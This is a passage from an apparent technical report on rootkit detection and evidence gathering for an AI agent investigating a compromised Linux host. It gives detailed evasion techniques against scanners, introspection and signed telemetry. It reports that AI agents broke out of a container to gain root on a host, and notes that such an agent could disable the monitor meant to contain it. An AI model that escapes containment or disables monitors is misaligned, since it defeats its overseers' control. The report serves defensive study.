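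The detector did much worse under conditions closer to real use. When it compared each batch with the previous 50, it caught every change, but only 28.1% of its alarms were correct. When its baseline came from the default setup, it also flagged every clean batch from a test with different numbers of files.

An agent called in after a break-in has no clean baseline for timing. If it compares current timings with recent ones, both include the rootkit's delay. Timing also does little to detect edited process records, because the edit adds no code that would slow the process listing. Ghodeshwar et al. describe a similar gap in earlier research, where the processor's event counters detected two kinds of rootkit that intercept kernel functions but missed those that edit kernel records.

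The table shows how the checks apply to the miner if the host's shell starts each program as requested and the intruder uses one technique at a time.

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or replace ps, ls and ss | Replaced program files | Preloaded libraries and all kernel techniques |
| Run a static ps | Replaced files, altered search paths and preloaded libraries | Kernel filters, edited records, namespaces |
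| Read /proc/4242 directly and compare with listings | Kernel filters that cover only listings; an empty directory mounted over /proc/4242 | Filters that also block direct reads, edited records, namespaces |
| Test every process number with system calls | Filters that cover /proc but not these calls; the mounted directory | Edited records, namespaces |
| Compare load and timing | Any technique on the host that leaves the miner's load visible; filters that slow listings | Falsified readings, idle malware |

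No row covers tampering below the kernel, where an intruder can falsify the result of every check.

### Rootkits that recognize the checking tool

Soon after Microsoft's first work on cross-view comparison, Wang and Beck (2005), in *Fast User-Mode Rootkit Scanner for the Enterprise*, described a scanner to detect all hiding in user space. Twenty years later, Soriano-Salvador, Guardiola Múzquiz and González Gómez (2025), in *User-space library rootkits revisited*, asked whether tools that run in user space can do this at all. They made four assumptions:

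- The rootkit controls user space and can replace programs and intercept library functions.
- The detection tool is the only trusted program in user space.
- The kernel is sound, but the tool runs no code inside it.
- The rootkit can recognize the tool by its contents, name, size or behaviour.

The researchers mainly targeted unhide. Ubuntu's packaged version uses shared libraries, so a preloaded library could fake the functions its tests rely on. The experimental version, unhide-ng, avoids this by making some system calls directly, so the researchers attacked the shell that starts it.

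To run a program, a shell makes a copy of itself, and the copy calls a function named execve to load the program. A preloaded library in the shell can supply a false execve. Through this one function, the researchers could do any of the following when they recognized the tool:

- They overwrote it with a fake version.
- They deleted every line of its output that reported a hidden process. A simulated terminal kept the remaining lines appearing at the normal pace.
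- They switched off the malicious library for the tool and for everything it started. The tool's ps and its own search then both found the hidden process, so it saw no discrepancy to report.
- They covered /proc with a copy that lacked the process. This defeated the scans of /proc but not the search through all process numbers.
- They started the tool in a new process namespace, where the hidden process had no number. This defeated all of its tests.

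In a further experiment, the rootkit used ptrace, Linux's debugging interface, to control a static program. The program made the getdents system call through a general-purpose library function instead of the usual directory-reading ones, but the rootkit paused it after the call and removed a file from the result in its memory. A static ps is vulnerable to the same method, despite the result in the table above.

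Soriano-Salvador and colleagues conclude that building user-space detectors without help from the kernel isn't worth the effort. They add that even a detector inside the kernel needs to deliver its findings through a channel that user-space programs can't alter. Signing the results doesn't solve this if the rootkit can read the signing key from the tool's memory.

The second conclusion applies directly to an agent, because even a clean harness receives whatever the host's shell and remote-login service send. The first conclusion is too strong as practical advice. It follows from the fourth assumption, and the researchers tested rootkits they had written to defeat particular tools. BusyBox still revealed Medusa's files, so an agent that skipped static tools would lose an easy way to catch similar rootkits.

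An agent can also write a new checking program for each investigation. A rootkit would not recognize that program by its name or contents, as it might a standard tool, but it could still watch for suspicious behaviour or start every unfamiliar program in a separate namespace.

### Checking tools with other tools

A new program needs a compiler, which turns source code into a form the machine can run. If the agent uses the compiler on the suspect host, that compiler may also be compromised. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives an extreme example. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a C compiler in three steps.

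Ken Thompson first added a rule that made the compiler recognize the login program's source code and insert a back door that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have spotted this rule. He then added a second rule, which made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both rules into the new version. Finally, he compiled the modified source once, installed the result and deleted both rules from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a compiler with both rules, and that compiler produced a login program with the back door.

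Reading the source of either program would reveal nothing. Comparing hashes with the official copy would not help if the same compiler produced that copy. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He used a compiler as his example, but noted that any program that handles other programs would work, and that such changes are harder to detect in lower-level programs.

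An agent faces the same regress when it checks ps with a hashing program, then checks the hashing program with another tool. Adding checks can't end the regress, because each one depends on something the agent has not yet checked, and on a single host they always depend on the kernel and the hardware. An operator can shorten the chain by building the tools on a separate machine and recording their hashes there. The agent then doesn't have to trust the host's compiler, but it still has to trust the host's kernel.

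According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on Thompson's lecture, a colleague noticed that Thompson's altered compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The planted code had a bug in how it copied a piece of text. Even well-designed concealment can fail through a small coding mistake, so checks from inside the host are worth running.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the evidence so far gives a 10% chance that the host has hidden malware. If malware is present, a rootkit removes it from the output of ps 98% of the time. If none is present, ps always gives a clean list. After a clean list, the chance of hidden malware is:

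(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.098 / 0.998 ≈ 9.8%

The list has barely changed the estimate, because a clean list was almost as likely with malware as without it. Now suppose the agent has a separate source that misses malware 20% of the time, such as data collected from outside the host. If that source finds nothing, the chance falls much further:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

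Adding the clean ps list to this source would lower the figure only to 2.1%, and that calculation assumes that a miss by one source doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

Commands that share a kernel don't meet that condition. `ps` and `ls /proc` make the same system call, so one filter can hide process 4242 from both. Once the agent has seen the first result, the second adds almost no information.

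An agent that treats results from the same host as independent could become badly overconfident. Suppose it starts with a 10% estimate that the host has hidden malware, then runs five commands that all find nothing. If it assumes that each command independently misses malware 20% of the time, it would multiply 0.2 by itself five times and lower its estimate to about 0.004%. But if one kernel filter controls all five results and hides the malware 98% of the time, the correct figure is 9.8%.

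SANS, a security training organization, recommends "several independent views" of a suspect host, and its examples include lists of kernel modules, rootkit scanners and live analysis of /proc. This advice can mislead because these three views all depend on the same kernel, even though they use different programs. They can expose an incomplete rootkit, but VoidLink removes itself from the module list.

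A discrepancy has much more effect on the estimate than a clean result. Suppose a search by process number disagrees with ps on half of the hosts with hidden malware and on 1% of clean hosts, where a process happened to end at the wrong moment. Starting from 10%, the two possible results give:

- disagreement: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009) ≈ 85%
- agreement: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.891) ≈ 5.3%

If the agent repeats the search and rules out harmless causes until only 0.1% of clean hosts would still show a disagreement, the first figure rises to about 98%. A confirmed disagreement is therefore strong evidence of tampering, but it may reveal only the hidden process and not the rootkit hiding it.

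The 5.3% estimate assumes that the search catches half of all hidden malware, and an agent rarely has grounds for such a figure. In *The Hidden Threat*, Stühn, Hilgert and Lambertz (2024) analyzed 21 Linux rootkits and found significant deficits in the standard detection tools. *Detecting hidden kernel modules in memory snapshots* (2025) presents a case study of modules that cross-view comparison doesn't flag. If a rootkit falsifies both routes, they are as likely to agree on a compromised host as on a clean one, and the estimate stays at 10%.

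## Collecting evidence from outside the host

An operator can avoid relying on a compromised kernel by collecting evidence at a point the intruder doesn't control. For a virtual machine, that point is usually the hypervisor, which supplies the machine's disk, memory and network connection. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes the first system of this kind, which relies on three properties of a hypervisor. Isolation means that software inside a virtual machine can't change the hypervisor. Inspection means that the hypervisor can read all of the machine's memory, processor registers and devices. Interposition means that it can step in when the machine attempts certain operations, such as changing a sensitive register.

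### Disk snapshots

A disk snapshot read on a clean machine reveals files that a rootkit hides on the live host, provided the suspect kernel is not involved in copying the disk. The operator should therefore use the storage system to make the copy, then attach it read-only to the clean machine.

Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection does this automatically. At least once a day, it clones each virtual machine's disk and compares the programs on it with known malware. It can't scan disks that customers encrypt with their own keys, and it reads only the vfat, ext2 and ext4 file systems. A server that uses XFS, another common Linux file system, would therefore get no disk findings, which an agent could mistake for a clean result.

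A snapshot lacks files that exist only in memory, as well as processes and connections. If the intruder copied the miner to `/dev/shm` and ran it from there, the program file would not be on the disk. Recent changes may be missing too, because Linux often holds new data in memory before writing it to disk.

An intruder can edit files before they are copied, but falsifying the copy itself requires control of the storage system, the hypervisor or the cloud account that manages them.

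### Memory images from the hypervisor

A memory image holds much of what a snapshot lacks. To create one, the hypervisor pauses the virtual machine, writes its memory to a file and lets it continue. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) explains that pausing keeps the memory's contents consistent with the addresses that refer to them. The operator doesn't have to install anything on the host, so Sanna and colleagues could copy the memory of Windows machines without getting past Windows' restrictions on loading drivers.

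The image should contain the kernel's records of the miner's process (4242) and its connection, at least part of the miner's code, and the rootkit. It won't show processes that ended long before the pause, or memory that the kernel had moved to disk.

The pause interrupts the machine's services, and an intruder may notice it from a gap in the system clock. The image can also capture the kernel partway through an update, when two records are briefly inconsistent even on an uncompromised machine. A second image taken a few seconds later can help rule this out.

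An intruder who controls the hypervisor can falsify the image or change the machine directly. Fu, Lin and Hamlen used such control to break the login checks of Linux and Windows automatically (*Subverting System Authentication with Context-Aware, Reactive Virtual Machine Introspection*). But a hypervisor is usually harder to attack than an operating system. Jain, Baig and colleagues counted 0.5 million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in Linux (*SoK*, 2014). From 2006 to early 2014, researchers reported 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux.

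### Turning raw memory into a process list

Memory is a series of unlabeled bytes. The ps command can get a list of processes from the kernel, but an observer outside the host has to work out which bytes describe a process. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap. Virtual machine introspection means solving it on a running machine, and programs such as Volatility use similar methods on a saved memory image.

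Linux describes each process in a record called `task_struct`, and each record contains a pointer to the next. An observer can follow this chain in four steps:

1. Read the processor register that locates the kernel's page tables. These tables convert the addresses in the kernel's pointers into physical positions in memory.
2. Find one record to start from, such as the record of the process that is running now.
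3. Read the process number and name, which lie at fixed distances from the start of the record.
4. Follow the pointer to the next record and repeat until the chain returns to the first one.

The distances in step 3 depend on the exact build of the kernel. On one test system, the record for process 1 began at address 0xdf830000, and the process number was 0x1ec bytes later, at 0xdf8301ec. Another build might keep a different value there. The observer therefore needs a description of the record's layout. The operator should get it from the Linux distributor or a clean copy of the kernel, because a description taken from the suspect host could be false.

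If a rootkit only filters directory listings, the chain still includes process 4242. Garfinkel and Rosenblum used this fact in their prototype, Livewire. One module, which they called a lie detector, ran ps and netstat on the host through a remote shell and compared the output with the kernel's records. It worked well against the rootkits they tested, all of which could hide processes. They had worried that reading the two views at different moments would cause false alarms, but it caused none in their tests.

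Google's service applies the method on a commercial scale. Every 30 minutes, it reads each machine's memory from the hypervisor without pausing the machine. It looks for code patterns typical of mining software and for processes that are waiting to run but are missing from the kernel's main list. The second check could expose a miner even if the intruder had edited its process record, an edit that defeats several of the checks run from inside the host. Google warns that it can't always tell which process a detected miner belongs to.

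Scanning on a schedule leaves gaps. A miner that runs for ten minutes between scans may escape detection, and an intruder who can predict a scan can restore the original records just before it. Scanning more often shortens the gaps but adds overhead. One system that Jain and colleagues surveyed took 50 milliseconds per scan, so scanning every five seconds kept its overhead at 1%. Others took several minutes to search a single image.

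### RealmEye and confidential virtual machines

Some cloud customers rent confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the hypervisor, so that the cloud company can't read their data. This protection also blocks ordinary introspection, so Google's service, for example, can't scan such machines.

*RealmEye*, published in August 2026, restores introspection for confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. Its code runs in the Realm Management Monitor, a small trusted layer that manages these machines and can read their memory. The hypervisor only passes along encrypted results, but it could still warn a rootkit of an upcoming scan, so RealmEye has a mode in which the monitor schedules the scans.

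In the Diamorphine test from the first section, RealmEye recovered the hidden process's number and name by following the kernel's chain of records. The researchers also checked the system-call table, which lists the function that handles each system call. After they loaded Diamorphine, the entries for listing directories and sending signals pointed outside the kernel's own code, which showed how the rootkit was hiding the process.

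Listing 50 processes took 1,161,396 processor cycles. Most of that came from converting addresses, which RealmEye does five times per process at about 4,523 cycles each:

50 × 5 × 4,523 = 1,130,750 cycles

The estimate is within 3% of the measurement, so the time should grow in proportion to the number of processes. Finding and checking the system-call table took about 165 times as long. Even the simplest single request from outside took 502 microseconds, nearly all of it spent passing the request between layers. No commercial hardware with this protection was available, so the researchers measured all this on a simulator. It doesn't model processor caches, and real machines could give quite different times.

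A rootkit that fully controls the kernel could make RealmEye's results wrong, although the RealmEye paper argues that they would still be correct. Diamorphine leaves the kernel's process records intact, but another rootkit with the same rights could change them. The paper also assumes that a register that locates part of the kernel's code is impossible to forge, although Linux itself sets that register when it starts.

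### Rootkits that deceive the outside observer

A rootkit can deceive the observer most simply by editing the process records so that the chain no longer includes process 4242. The observer can then search all of memory for anything that resembles a process record, whether or not a pointer leads to it. The rootkit can try to evade this search by altering the hidden record so that it no longer looks like one. Some researchers counter this by changing each field of a process record in a test kernel to see which changes crash it. They then search only for patterns in the fields that a rootkit can't safely alter.

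Bahram, Jiang and colleagues (2010), in *DKSM*, showed a more serious problem. An outside observer assumes that the kernel still uses its records in the usual way, and an intruder who controls the kernel can change that. They demonstrated this on Ubuntu 9.04:

- They found the two kernel instructions that read process numbers when programs such as ps ask for them.
- They made a second copy of all the numbers elsewhere in memory.
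- They redirected the two instructions to the copy.
- They wrote false numbers into the original records, which the kernel no longer used for this purpose.

ps still printed the right numbers, but XenAccess, an introspection tool, reported numbers from the Fibonacci sequence. In other tests, the researchers hid an open network port from XenAccess and gave false names for kernel modules to both XenAccess and the host's own lsmod command. An intruder who controls both views can make them agree, and then a lie detector like Livewire's finds nothing. The changes slowed a web server by 2.7%, which was less than the normal variation between runs.

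Saved memory images have the same weakness because they contain the same false records. In the miner example, the intruder could change process 4242's original record to show the name and number of a harmless program, and also make ps omit the process. An agent reading the image would find the record but have no obvious reason to suspect it.

The most direct way to make the attack harder is to compare the kernel's code in memory with a known-good copy, as Google's service does. This would have caught all three demonstrations, because each changed the kernel's instructions. A hypervisor can also prevent such changes by making the kernel's code read-only. Livewire did this and stopped every kernel backdoor in its tests from installing itself.

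Bahram and colleagues describe two ways an intruder can evade a code check. The first exploits the processor's caches so that the processor runs altered code while an observer reads the original. The second chains together fragments of the kernel's existing code, which adds no new code for the check to find. This method works even if the hypervisor blocks unapproved code, but the researchers didn't build it.

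Another defence is for the hypervisor to read the register that holds the address of the running process's page tables. The processor must load this address to run the process, so if the address belongs to no process in the kernel's list, a process is hidden. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (2023) describes a different method, which builds a process list from the system calls that the hypervisor observes. A miner has to make system calls to reach its pool, so it would be hard to keep off this list. But an intruder could defeat both methods by running the miner as a thread inside a legitimate process.

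Jain and colleagues conclude that researchers have largely solved the engineering problem of reading a cooperative kernel's memory, but not the security problem of reading a hostile one. RealmEye is twelve years newer and still relies on records that the kernel maintains. A clean result from introspection is therefore good evidence that the host has no rootkit that filters output, as most of this report's examples do, but weaker evidence that it has no intruder who expected an outside observer.

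The operator also has to protect the analysis tool, because its input comes from a machine the intruder controls. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that a rootkit could link a list of records into a loop, so that the tool never finishes, or plant malformed data that exploits a bug in the tool. The tool should run in isolation with a time limit, and the harness should report a timeout to the agent as a failure.

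### Network and cloud records

Network records don't depend on what the host's kernel reports. The miner has to exchange data with its pool to earn money, and that traffic leaves the host through equipment that belongs to someone else. Cloud companies can record it in flow logs. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each entry covers one flow of traffic through one network interface and identifies it by its two addresses, two port numbers and protocol.

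Suppose the Arch rootkit has removed the miner's connection from the output of ss. The flow log still contains an entry like this one:

| Source | Source port | Destination | Destination port | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.12 (the host) | 51544 | 203.0.113.7 | 3333 | TCP |

The agent can search the saved ss output for the same five values. If they are missing, the connection may be hidden, but the agent should first rule out harmless causes. The connection may have opened and closed between two runs of ss. It may also belong to a container, since ss normally lists only the connections in its own network namespace. A connection that appears in the flow log for hours but never in repeated ss runs, including runs in every container, is strong evidence of concealment.

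The entry doesn't identify the process, because the network doesn't carry that information. The agent could look in a memory image for the record of the same connection and trace it to the process that has it open. This may fail because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a malicious kernel module can place packets directly in the outgoing traffic queue, which records neither a connection nor a process. In that case, the agent should report that the host is contacting a mining pool and that the agent could not identify the program responsible.

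Traffic shows up later in flow logs than in the output of commands on the host. AWS groups traffic into periods of up to ten minutes by default. Customers can shorten this to one minute, and on newer Nitro machines it is always one minute or less. Vantage, a company that tracks cloud costs, quotes AWS as saying that delivery typically takes another five to ten minutes, depending on where the customer stores the logs. An agent that checks the log right after running ss may find nothing because the entry hasn't arrived yet.

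In its flow logs, AWS marks a period NODATA if there was no traffic and SKIPDATA if it failed to record some, so only NODATA supports a claim that the host was inactive on the network. But an older O'Reilly book lists several kinds of traffic that the logs never record, including queries to Amazon's own DNS server, which translates names into addresses. An intruder who hid stolen data in those queries would leave no flow record of them.

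Collecting flow logs doesn't slow the network, but AWS charges for processing and storing them. An intruder with kernel rights on the host can't edit the logs, and needs access to the cloud account to delete them or switch them off. However, even an intruder with only ordinary user rights can send the miner's traffic through a relay, and the log would then record the relay's address instead of the pool's.

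### Physical machines

A physical server with no hypervisor offers fewer options. The operator can remove its disk and copy it on another machine, and can record traffic at the network switch, but collecting the server's memory from outside is difficult.

Investigators usually copy a host's memory by running a program on it, such as LiME, a kernel module, or Microsoft's AVML, which runs in user space. One problem, according to *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025), is that malware can intercept the functions these programs use and supply false data. The paper also warns that no software-only method can guarantee a reliable image.

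The second problem affects clean machines too. The program copies memory piece by piece while the kernel keeps changing it, so the image combines data from many moments. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, measured the effect by recording everything the kernel wrote while they copied an Ubuntu machine's 4 GiB of memory ten times. No one was using the machine during the copies, which took about nine minutes on average. Every image contained errors, and 22.56% of the process records conflicted with other records they pointed to.

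Some of these errors look like an attack. In one image, parts of the graphical login manager's memory appeared to belong to an office program and an email program. An agent could easily report this as malicious code injection. The errors affected every Linux analysis command the researchers studied except one, which searches the whole image for process records instead of following pointers. An agent with this kind of image should start with that command and treat a single odd pointer as weak evidence.

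If an operator has no better method, Oliveri and Balzarotti recommend a kernel module that sends the memory image over the network, because it disturbs the least memory for the time it takes. AVML caused almost twice as many kernel writes as LiME.

Hardware can read a host's memory without going through its kernel. Copilot, a research system that Jain and colleagues describe, used an expansion card to copy a server's memory to a second machine. The card couldn't read the processor register that locates the page tables, which made the copied memory harder to interpret. A system can also block such a card from parts of memory.

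Firmware can also collect evidence from memory. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) presents UEberForensIcs, which copies memory after a restart, before the old contents fade. The operating system is no longer running, so the image comes from a single moment, and the firmware overwrites only small parts of the old memory contents. The researchers tested it on a virtual machine and have not yet shown that it works on a range of real hardware.

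Both methods require the operator to install the card or firmware before the break-in. Ordinary introspection also requires preparation, because it needs a hypervisor beneath the system. *Follow the WhiteRabbit* (Proskurin, Kirsch and Zarras, 2018) describes an attempt to remove this requirement by placing a small hypervisor under a running system. However, an intruder who controls the kernel may be able to interfere while the hypervisor loads.

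### Comparing the sources

The table's last column shows the least control an intruder needs to make each source misleading, assuming the operator collects it as described above.

| Source | Freshness | Coverage | Cost | Control needed to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk snapshot | Moment of the copy | Stored files, including hidden ones; no processes or connections | Storage space | Administrator, to change files beforehand; storage system or cloud account, to change the copy |
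| Memory image from the hypervisor | Moment of the pause | Processes, connections and rootkit code | Brief interruption, a large file and skilled analysis | Kernel, to plant false records; hypervisor, to change the image |
| Introspection | Seconds to 30 minutes, depending on the schedule | Chosen kernel records and code | Advance setup; about 1% overhead in one system | Kernel, to plant false records; hypervisor or other monitoring layer, to change results |
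| Flow logs | Roughly 5 to 20 minutes | Addresses and ports; no processes | Fees for processing and storage | Ordinary user, to disguise the destination; cloud account, to delete records |
| Memory image from software on the host | Spread over several minutes | Most of memory, with many internal conflicts | Free tools, but extra load on the host | Kernel |
| Memory image from a card or firmware | Moment of the copy or restart | Most of memory, sometimes without processor registers | Advance installation; a restart for the firmware method | Kernel, to plant false records or block a card; firmware, to change the image |

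These sources are not fully independent, because one cloud account can often delete disk snapshots and switch off both memory scanning and flow logs. Malware like the program in the Arch attack searches for access tokens, so an intruder may find that account's credentials on the host. The operator should keep those credentials off the host and give the agent read-only access to the evidence.

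## Building a telemetry feed the agent can verify

A snapshot or memory image shows a host at one moment, usually after the break-in. Telemetry is an ongoing record of events on the host, such as process starts, file changes and connections. It can cover the period before the intruder took over the kernel, when the kernel still reported accurately. If those records have already reached a machine the intruder can't alter, a rootkit installed later can't remove them.

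To build such a feed, an operator installs collectors on a clean host. The collectors record each library and kernel module as it loads, number and sign each record, and immediately send it off the host to an append-only store. An alarm sounds if records stop arriving.

### Starting on a clean host

If the operator installs a collector after a break-in, the compromised kernel may feed it false data from the start, and the intruder can copy its signing key. The operator should therefore include the collector in the image used to start new servers, and register its key with the outside store before the server accepts its first connection.

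Starting the feed early also lets the operator learn what is normal for the server. In its guide to detecting Linux rootkits, Elastic recommends tuning eBPF alerts for each environment, because security products load eBPF programs too.

A rootkit installed after the collector could load before it on the next reboot. SANSAR's kernel module could do this because it loads from the early start-up image. The collector should watch that image for changes, since the change is made before the reboot, when the collector is still the one that loaded first.

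### Recording the moment of loading

A rootkit can't hide anything until it runs, so the best events to record are those that bring it onto the host and start it. Searching for known rootkit files is much less reliable. Elastic submitted ten Linux rootkits to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. For Diamorphine, 33 of 66 engines raised an alert, but only 8 of 64 did after Elastic removed the symbol names, which doesn't change what the program does. For another rootkit, Kovid, the number fell from 27 to one.

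For preloaded libraries, the collector needs to record any change to `/etc/ld.so.preload` and the loader's other settings. It also needs to record the environment of each new process, because an ordinary user can preload a library with an environment variable and never touch that file. In one intrusion that Elastic observed, the attackers copied a library into a hidden directory under `/tmp`, then moved it to `/usr/local/lib` as `libz.so.1`, the name of a common compression library. The final name looks harmless, but a record of the move would show that the file came from a hidden directory.

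Elastic recommends recording the system calls that load kernel modules, whichever program makes them, because a rootkit can avoid the usual loading commands, such as `insmod`. The Reptile rootkit's loader, for example, decrypts its module in memory and passes it directly to the kernel with the `init_module` system call. That module then loads a second one from inside the kernel without a system call, so recording system calls captures only the first load, but that is enough to alert an investigator.

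Elastic's sample rule for auditd, Linux's audit service, produces a record when the call that loads a module ends. The rule caught the Diamorphine rootkit, but a module's start-up code runs during that call, so a rootkit designed to do so could suppress the record of its own loading. A sensor that reports at the start of the call would be safer, and it would be safest if the kernel also had to wait until the outside store confirmed that it had the record.

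The collector should record the calls that load and attach eBPF programs. Kernels also commonly log a warning when an eBPF program uses the function that writes to another process's memory, as eBPF rootkits do. That warning exposed Boopkit, the rootkit in Bengen's sample output.

An agent can later compare these records with what the host reports. If the store has a record of a module loading but none of its removal, and `lsmod` doesn't list the module, it is probably hidden. Similarly, a start record for the miner, process 4242, with no exit record and no line in `ps`, suggests that the process is hidden. Elastic's sample rule covers only module loading, so an operator who wants to detect hidden modules this way must also record removals.

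### Sending records away at once

Rootkits often erase evidence of their installation. The installer for Singularity, an open-source rootkit, clears the system journal and overwrites its own files with random data so that nobody can recover them. Another rootkit, bds, empties the kernel message buffer, where the warning about an unofficial module would appear. These actions affect only data still on the host, not log entries already sent to another machine.

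Records therefore need to leave the host before the intruder can delete them. Suppose the module's clean-up script finishes two seconds after the module loads. A collector that sends each record within a few milliseconds will have delivered the evidence by then. One that sends records in batches every ten seconds may still be holding the evidence, and the intruder can delete it. Batching saves some network traffic, but an operator should exempt the few event types that show a takeover in progress.

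### Numbers and signatures

Each record has a number one higher than the last. A jump from record 40 to record 43 in the store means that two are missing, but it doesn't show whether an intruder or a network fault removed them.

The signature ties each record to a key that the operator registered for that collector. This prevents another machine from sending records in the host's name and exposes any change made on the way to the store. The signature has to cover the record's number as well as its content. Otherwise, someone who can intercept the traffic could delete a record and renumber the rest.

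An intruder with root access can usually use the collector's key, and so can forge records that have not yet been sent. Suppose records 41 and 42 describe the break-in and are still queued when the intruder gains access to the key. The intruder could replace them with harmless records that have the same numbers and valid signatures.

A key that changes after every record prevents this. The collector starts with a secret key K₀, which the verifier also holds. It protects record i with a code computed from the record and the current key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

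tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, recordᵢ)
Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

MAC is a function that only someone with the key can compute, and H is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. An intruder who seizes K₄₃ can work out K₄₄ and every later key, but not K₄₁ or K₄₂. The intruder can delete the two waiting records but can't replace them, so deleting them leaves a gap.

Keeping the key in a security chip prevents an intruder from copying it and signing records elsewhere, but software with enough rights on the host can still use the chip to sign anything.

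### Append-only storage and alarms

The credentials on the host should only let the collector add records. If they also let it delete or overwrite records, an intruder who steals them can erase the history remotely. The store should reject any new record that reuses an existing record's number, and keep the attempt as evidence. It should also limit how much data it accepts, since an intruder who can't delete records could try to fill the storage with meaningless ones.

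Numbering exposes a gap only when the next record arrives, and none will arrive if the intruder kills the collector. The collector should therefore send a short "still running" record, or heartbeat, at fixed intervals. With a heartbeat every ten seconds and an alarm after three misses, the operator learns within about 30 seconds that the collector has stopped. The alarm has to run outside the host, and it will sometimes sound for an ordinary crash or network failure.

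The feed should mark any period of silence as missing data. Otherwise, an agent that sees no events between 14:05 and 14:20 may conclude that nothing happened on the host in those 15 minutes.

### A correctly signed false record

These protections apply to a record after the sensor has written it. The table shows five records from the miner's host, all with valid signatures and consecutive numbers.

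| Number | Host time | Event | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,228 | 14:03:05 | Process 4242 started from `/opt/cache` | Yes |
| 18,229 | 14:03:06 | New file, `helper.ko`, in `/opt/cache` | Yes |
| 18,230 | 14:03:07 | Request to load kernel module `helper` | Yes |
| 18,231 | 14:03:12 | Process 4242 exited normally | No |
| 18,232 | 14:03:20 | Heartbeat: all sensors working | No |

Once the module is running, it gives the sensor a false exit event for process 4242. The collector, working as designed, adds the next number to the event and signs the result with the genuine key. The changing key doesn't help, because the intruder doesn't need to alter an old record. The false exit also defeats the comparison described earlier, since an agent would now expect ps to omit the process.

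The signature shows that record 18,231 came from this collector, and the sequence number shows that no record is missing between 18,230 and 18,232, but neither shows that process 4242 stopped. To check that, the agent needs a source that does not get its information from the same kernel, such as the network's flow log. If that log shows the host still exchanging data with the mining pool at 15:00, some program on the host is still mining, and the agent should doubt the exit record.

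An unbroken run of sequence numbers also doesn't prove that the sensor reported everything it should have. If the rootkit suppresses an event before the collector numbers it, the next event takes that number, leaving no gap.

### Sensors that share the host's kernel

Many current collectors use eBPF. Wake recommends one of them, Kunai, to investigators, saying it gives "a record that a compromised host cannot quietly edit afterward". *Agent-Warden* is much more cautious. Its design requires the kernel, the eBPF system and the privileged program that loads the monitor all to remain trustworthy, and it assumes that the adversary has not gained kernel rights.

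Wake's claim holds for records that left the host before the takeover. It doesn't hold for records still stored there, which an intruder with root rights can delete, or for anything the sensor writes after the intruder controls the kernel. An eBPF monitor also passes its events to an ordinary program, which stores or sends them. Anyone with root rights can stop or replace that program without touching the kernel.

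It is safer to assume the kernel is intact when ordinary users can't easily gain root access. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes a test from mid-October. OpenAI's agents searched the kernel's code for flaws that a user with few rights could reach, tried to reproduce each one in an isolated environment, and then wrote exploits and patches. Of 2,308 candidate flaws, they reproduced 1,724 within 30 hours. They produced 948 working exploits that could give an ordinary local user root on a widely used Linux distribution. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit.

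The number does not measure how likely an intruder is to control any particular kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the company's pipeline generated patches for the 948 flaws and that kernel maintainers are moving quickly to fix them. A host is safer than it was before the test once it installs the fixes, but it remains exposed until then. Intruders can also use similar models to look for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

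*Agent-Warden* is particularly vulnerable to this change because it treats the monitored agent as untrusted but relies on the kernel to contain it. According to SecurityWeek, some of OpenAI's agents used a known kernel flaw in July to break out of a container and gain root on the host. An agent that did this on a host running *Agent-Warden* would have the rights to disable its monitor.

A collector that records only module loads would also miss some of the exploits. The Hacker News lists at least ten new exploitation techniques from the test, five of which change the kernel's data. An intruder who gains root this way loads no module. The first sign might be a process running as root whose parent ran under an ordinary account, with no record of `sudo` or another approved way to gain root.

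An operator can use both Wake's advice and *Agent-Warden*'s assumption by setting a cut-off at the earliest time the intruder could have controlled the kernel. Records that reached the store before then are strong evidence, but later ones are only unverified reports from a host the intruder may control. In the example, the module load suggests a cut-off of 14:03:07. If an older record shows the web server's account starting a root process at 13:20, the cut-off moves back to 13:20, and the 43 minutes of records after that lose most of their value as evidence. The time someone noticed the intrusion doesn't affect the cut-off, because the takeover may have happened days earlier.

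### What a kernel monitor adds before the cut-off

*Agent-Warden* can still help keep an investigating agent's own processes and files on the suspect host from later being mistaken for the intruder's work. The monitor marks the agent's processes, and the mark passes to any process they start, any ordinary file they write, and any process that later reads such a file.

*Agent-Warden* tested this with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which a separate program that the agent had not started later read. An ordinary application log could not link the events past the file, while *Agent-Warden* reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on both types of processor tested. It added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time.

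A mark doesn't prove that the agent caused an action. The intruder's program also receives a mark if it reads a file that the agent wrote. When a child process exits, it passes its mark to its parent, even if the parent used none of its output. Marks on files can also disappear when the host restarts or runs short of memory.

Even on an intact kernel, the monitor misses file reads and writes that a program makes by mapping the file into memory. It also misses operations through io_uring, an interface that lets a program submit many file and network requests together. Elastic describes a tool, RingReaper, that uses this interface to avoid monitors. Auditd can record that a program used io_uring, but not which file it opened. A feed therefore has to include a description of what each sensor covers, or the agent may assume that an unmonitored operation never happened.

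### Measured boot and remote attestation

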